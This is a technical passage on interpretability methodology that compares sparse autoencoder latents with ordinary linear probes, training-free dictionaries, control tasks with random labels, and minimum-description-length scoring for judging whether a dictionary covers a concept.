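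With free weights, the dictionary contributes by concentrating the information in a few latents. This is still a substantial contribution when $k$ is 2 and the activation has thousands of dimensions. By $k=128$ it is hard to say what the dictionary contributes, and the natural comparison is with a probe that uses no dictionary.

### Groups of up to 128 latents against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues made that comparison on their 113 yes-or-no tasks. They took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the top $k$ latents, using dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. They compared this with five ordinary methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

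With the middle dictionary, the group size $k$ ranged from 1 to 512. Held-out AUROC rose with each increase in $k$ on almost every task, usually smoothly, though on some tasks it jumped at a particular size. A jump could mean that the group had gained a missing piece of the concept, while a smooth rise looks more like the slow approach to a linear probe that the calculation predicts.

Even with 128 latents, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for conditions that might favour a dictionary, varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped training labels from 0 to 50%. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions, and the results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

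How often SAE probes win depends on the probe they are compared with. In one test on 60 of the tasks, taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text raised the SAE probes' share of wins to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also combine tokens, using a learned weighting.

None of this shows whether the dictionaries contain the concepts. A perfect latent for "starts with L" could only tie with a good linear probe, because both would get every answer right. A latent with 0.95 accuracy would lose to a probe with 0.99, but most people would still say the dictionary covers the concept. Conversely, a group of 128 latents can beat a linear probe because the encoder is nonlinear, even if none of the latents has anything to do with the concept.

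Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the SAE's losses to the aim of the tasks. Detecting a concept already named suits a probe, and the SAE starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction holds less information than the activation. They think its strength is finding concepts that nobody specified, such as what makes people click on a headline. A coverage audit falls between these cases because it uses known concepts to estimate how well someone without labels could have found them in the dictionary. A probe can't compete at that task because it needs labels for training.

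Kantamneni and colleagues found latents for particular tasks that show the score and the concept can be only loosely connected. For each task, they took the best of the 128 candidate latents and had a language model describe it.

| Task | Description of the best latent | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | Specific rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlours | 0.999 |
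| Place is in Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| News topic (three tasks) | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.988 to 0.991 |
| Headline dates from the Obama years | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation | 0.782 |

The Italian latent probably does respond to Italian things but has a bad description. On the news data, a single latent scored about 0.99 on three different topics, which no latent for one topic could do. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute its success to the length of the texts. The latent would count as covering three concepts at almost any threshold, even at $k=1$.

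The "living room" latent is a cleaner case, but its AUROC dropped to 0.64 on French sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responds most to English and not at all to French. The dictionary covers the concept if the concept on the list is the English phrase, but if it is the room itself, the English examples gave a false impression of coverage.

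### A dictionary without a training run

If a large group mostly copies a probe, an untrained dictionary should catch up with a trained one as $k$ grows. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested such a dictionary on Gemma 3 4B. They built it from the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token and has one row of numbers per token. They kept only the sign of each number, grouped tokens with similar sign patterns, and merged the groups into 16,000 concepts. A concept is more active on an input the more closely the signs of the activation match the concept's pattern.

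The model's training shaped the matrix, so the dictionary is not random, but building the dictionary required no text, labels or optimisation. The dictionary was compared with a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 25.

Both dictionaries were evaluated with the same $k$-sparse probing, with activations averaged over each text, on four collections: news articles, encyclopedia entries, parliamentary proceedings in several languages, and biographies. The table gives accuracy on held-out texts over three random seeds. The retained share is the training-free dictionary's accuracy above chance divided by the SAE's accuracy above chance.

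| $k$ | Trained SAE | Training-free | Difference, with 95% interval | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 | −0.054 ± 0.028 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.880 | −0.041 ± 0.019 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 | −0.020 ± 0.008 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 | −0.011 ± 0.005 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 | −0.004 ± 0.003 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 | +0.002 ± 0.006 | 100% |

The retained share understates the gap at $k=1$. The SAE was wrong on 10.9% of the texts and the training-free dictionary on 16.3%, about 1.5 times as many. The difference shrinks with every increase in $k$, and at $k=50$ its interval includes zero.

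Nalagatla and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that their concepts detect types of token, so none of them stands for "sports article". A classifier that adds up fifty of them can still recognize sports articles from scores and the names of sports and teams. An auditor using $k=50$ would credit both dictionaries equally with a concept that only one of them might hold in a single unit.

The SAE and the training-free dictionary also performed equally well at $k=50$ at layers 19 and 32, with a separately trained SAE at each layer. At layer 32 the gap again shrank steadily, from 0.073 at $k=1$. At layer 19 they were already level at $k=1$, and the SAE's lead peaked at 0.024 at $k=5$ before disappearing. At layer 5 the training-free dictionary trailed at every size, by 0.072 at $k=10$ and 0.032 at $k=50$, probably because the output matrix carries little information about such an early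 layer. An SAE with 262,144 latents did no better than the training-free dictionary at any $k$ on the two collections used for that comparison. On the same two collections, measuring signs relative to the average activation in running text instead of the average over isolated tokens shrank the gap at $k=1$ from 0.059 to 0.018.

They ran a second test that removes concepts instead of reading them, using a larger catalogue of about 423,000 concepts built by the same sign method from the model's activations on single tokens at the SAE's layer. The test deletes the units most associated with one class and checks whether a probe for that class fails while probes for the other classes survive. Deleting one or two units worked for the SAE but did nothing for the sign-based catalogue. From five units up the results were level, and at fifty the catalogue was slightly ahead. In both tests at layer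 25, the SAE's advantage was in its smallest groups.

### The top k against all latents

The calculation also affects how to interpret scores that compare a small group with the whole dictionary. Yao and colleagues divide the accuracy of a probe on the top $k$ latents by the accuracy of a probe on all of them. For their SAE, a probe on the single best latent reached about 82% of the full accuracy, a higher share than for most other designs they tested.

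This ratio doesn't subtract chance. On a balanced task with a full accuracy of 0.95, a ratio of 82% would mean an accuracy of 0.78, which is only 62% of the way from chance to the full score. A latent at chance would get a ratio of 53%. The retained share used by Nalagatla and colleagues avoids this problem.

The denominator, the score on all latents, causes another problem. For any dictionary that reconstructs well, this score is roughly that of a linear probe, so it differs between dictionaries only when they have lost information. Suppose one dictionary scores 0.80 with its best latent and 0.95 with all latents, while another scores 0.78 and 0.85. The ratios are 84% and 92%, so the second dictionary looks more concentrated because it lost more information. Dividing instead by the score of a probe on the raw activations, which is the same for both dictionaries, gives 84% and 82%.

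The ratio is more useful for comparing concepts within one dictionary. A low score at $k=1$ might mean that the task is hard or that the concept is spread over many latents, and the full score helps tell which. If all the latents together reach only 0.70, the model probably doesn't represent the concept linearly, so any dictionary is unlikely to isolate it.

### Scoring the same group on random labels

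Researchers probing earlier language models had a similar debate over whether a probe reads a concept or learns it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They propose also training the probe on a second task with meaningless labels.

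Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 options, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it for every occurrence of the word. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's label. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal the memorising, because they mostly contain the same words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

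| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network can memorise nearly everything. Cutting it to ten units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task and removes much of the memorising. Limiting $k$ has a similar effect on a group of latents.

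To apply the same control to a group, an auditor draws as many random words as the concept has, matched for frequency, uses the labels to pick a group of $k$ latents for them, and scores the group on new text. Suppose a dictionary has a separate latent for each name of a weekday. The union of the seven has an F1 of 1 for "weekday". If seven random words each have their own latent, the union of those latents also has an F1 of 1, so the selectivity is zero. The dictionary has latents that detect the individual words, but the labels determine which ones to group.

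A single latent that covered all seven names would have an F1 of 1 at $k=1$. For a random list of seven equally frequent words, the best possible F1 would be 0.25, from a latent that covers one of them. The two L latents also pass easily, because together they cover thousands of words, and no pair of latents would do that for a random list of the same length. Whether a split passes the control task therefore depends on how many separate facts had to come from the labels.

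*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the random task's labels are unrelated to the representation. Its probe, which works through a prompt, scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gave it the worst selectivity of the probes tested, although other evidence in the paper favored it. The paper argues that if the probe alone had learned the random task, it should succeed on any representation. The objection clearly holds for latents, because a group can match a random list of words only if the dictionary has latents for those words. Low selectivity can mean that the search is too free or that the dictionary has many latents for individual words, and a dictionary shouldn't lose credit for the latter.

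Controls can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

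The same shuffle would expose the latent that scored 0.99 on three news topics. If the labels are shuffled only among texts of similar length, a latent that measures length scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Charging for the choice of latents

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take a different approach. They imagine one person sending labels, in as few bits as possible, to another who already has the activations. The sender can train a probe to predict the labels, but must then use bits to send both the probe and corrections for its mistakes. A complicated probe can therefore be accurate and still save few bits.

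They repeated the control task on ELMo. At the lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). The description length was about 163,000 bits for the real labels and 267,000 for the random ones. Their method also prunes the probe during training. The probe for the real labels kept 33 and 49 units in its hidden layers, out of 1,000 each, and the one for the random labels kept 214 and 137. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of the ten probe designs they tried at this layer, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

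For a group of latents under a rule with no weights, the cost is easy to write down. With $m$ latents in the dictionary, $n$ balanced examples and an error rate of $\epsilon$, the total is about

$$\log_2\binom{m}{k} + n\left[-\epsilon \log_2 \epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)\right]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the group, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors. The table applies this to invented groups from a dictionary of 16,384 latents, with 1,024 examples. Sending the labels directly takes 1,024 bits. The useless latents are the ones from the last section, which fire at random and look good only because the search picked them.

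| Group | Accuracy | Naming the group | Correcting errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0.90 | 14 | 480 | 494 |
| Five latents | 0.91 | 63 | 447 | 510 |
| Five latents | 0.93 | 63 | 375 | 438 |
| One useless latent | 0.56 | 14 | 1,013 | 1,027 |
| Five useless latents, majority vote | 0.61 | 63 | 988 | 1,051 |

Going from one latent to five saves bits only if the accuracy rises from 0.90 to about 0.915 or more. Both useless groups take more bits than sending the labels directly, so counting bits removes the apparent gain from searching without the need for held-out data. Fitted weights would add more bits, and each doubling of the dictionary's width would add one bit per latent in the group.

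The formula assumes that every latent is equally likely to be chosen, and counting the bits needed to encode the weights takes further assumptions. Voita and Titov's online code avoids both sets of assumptions. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and retrains the probe on all the labels sent so far before predicting the next block. For a group of latents, the sender would also reselect the latents at each step. If finding a good group takes hundreds of labels, the probe would predict the early blocks badly, which would lengthen the code.

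A dictionary that isolates a concept should do well when labels are scarce, because a few dozen are enough to pick out one accurate latent but rarely enough to fit a good probe on thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to testing this with 2 to 1,024 training examples, and SAE probes had no average advantage at any of those sizes. However, their groups had 16 or 128 latents, and a group that large loses much of the benefit of a short search.
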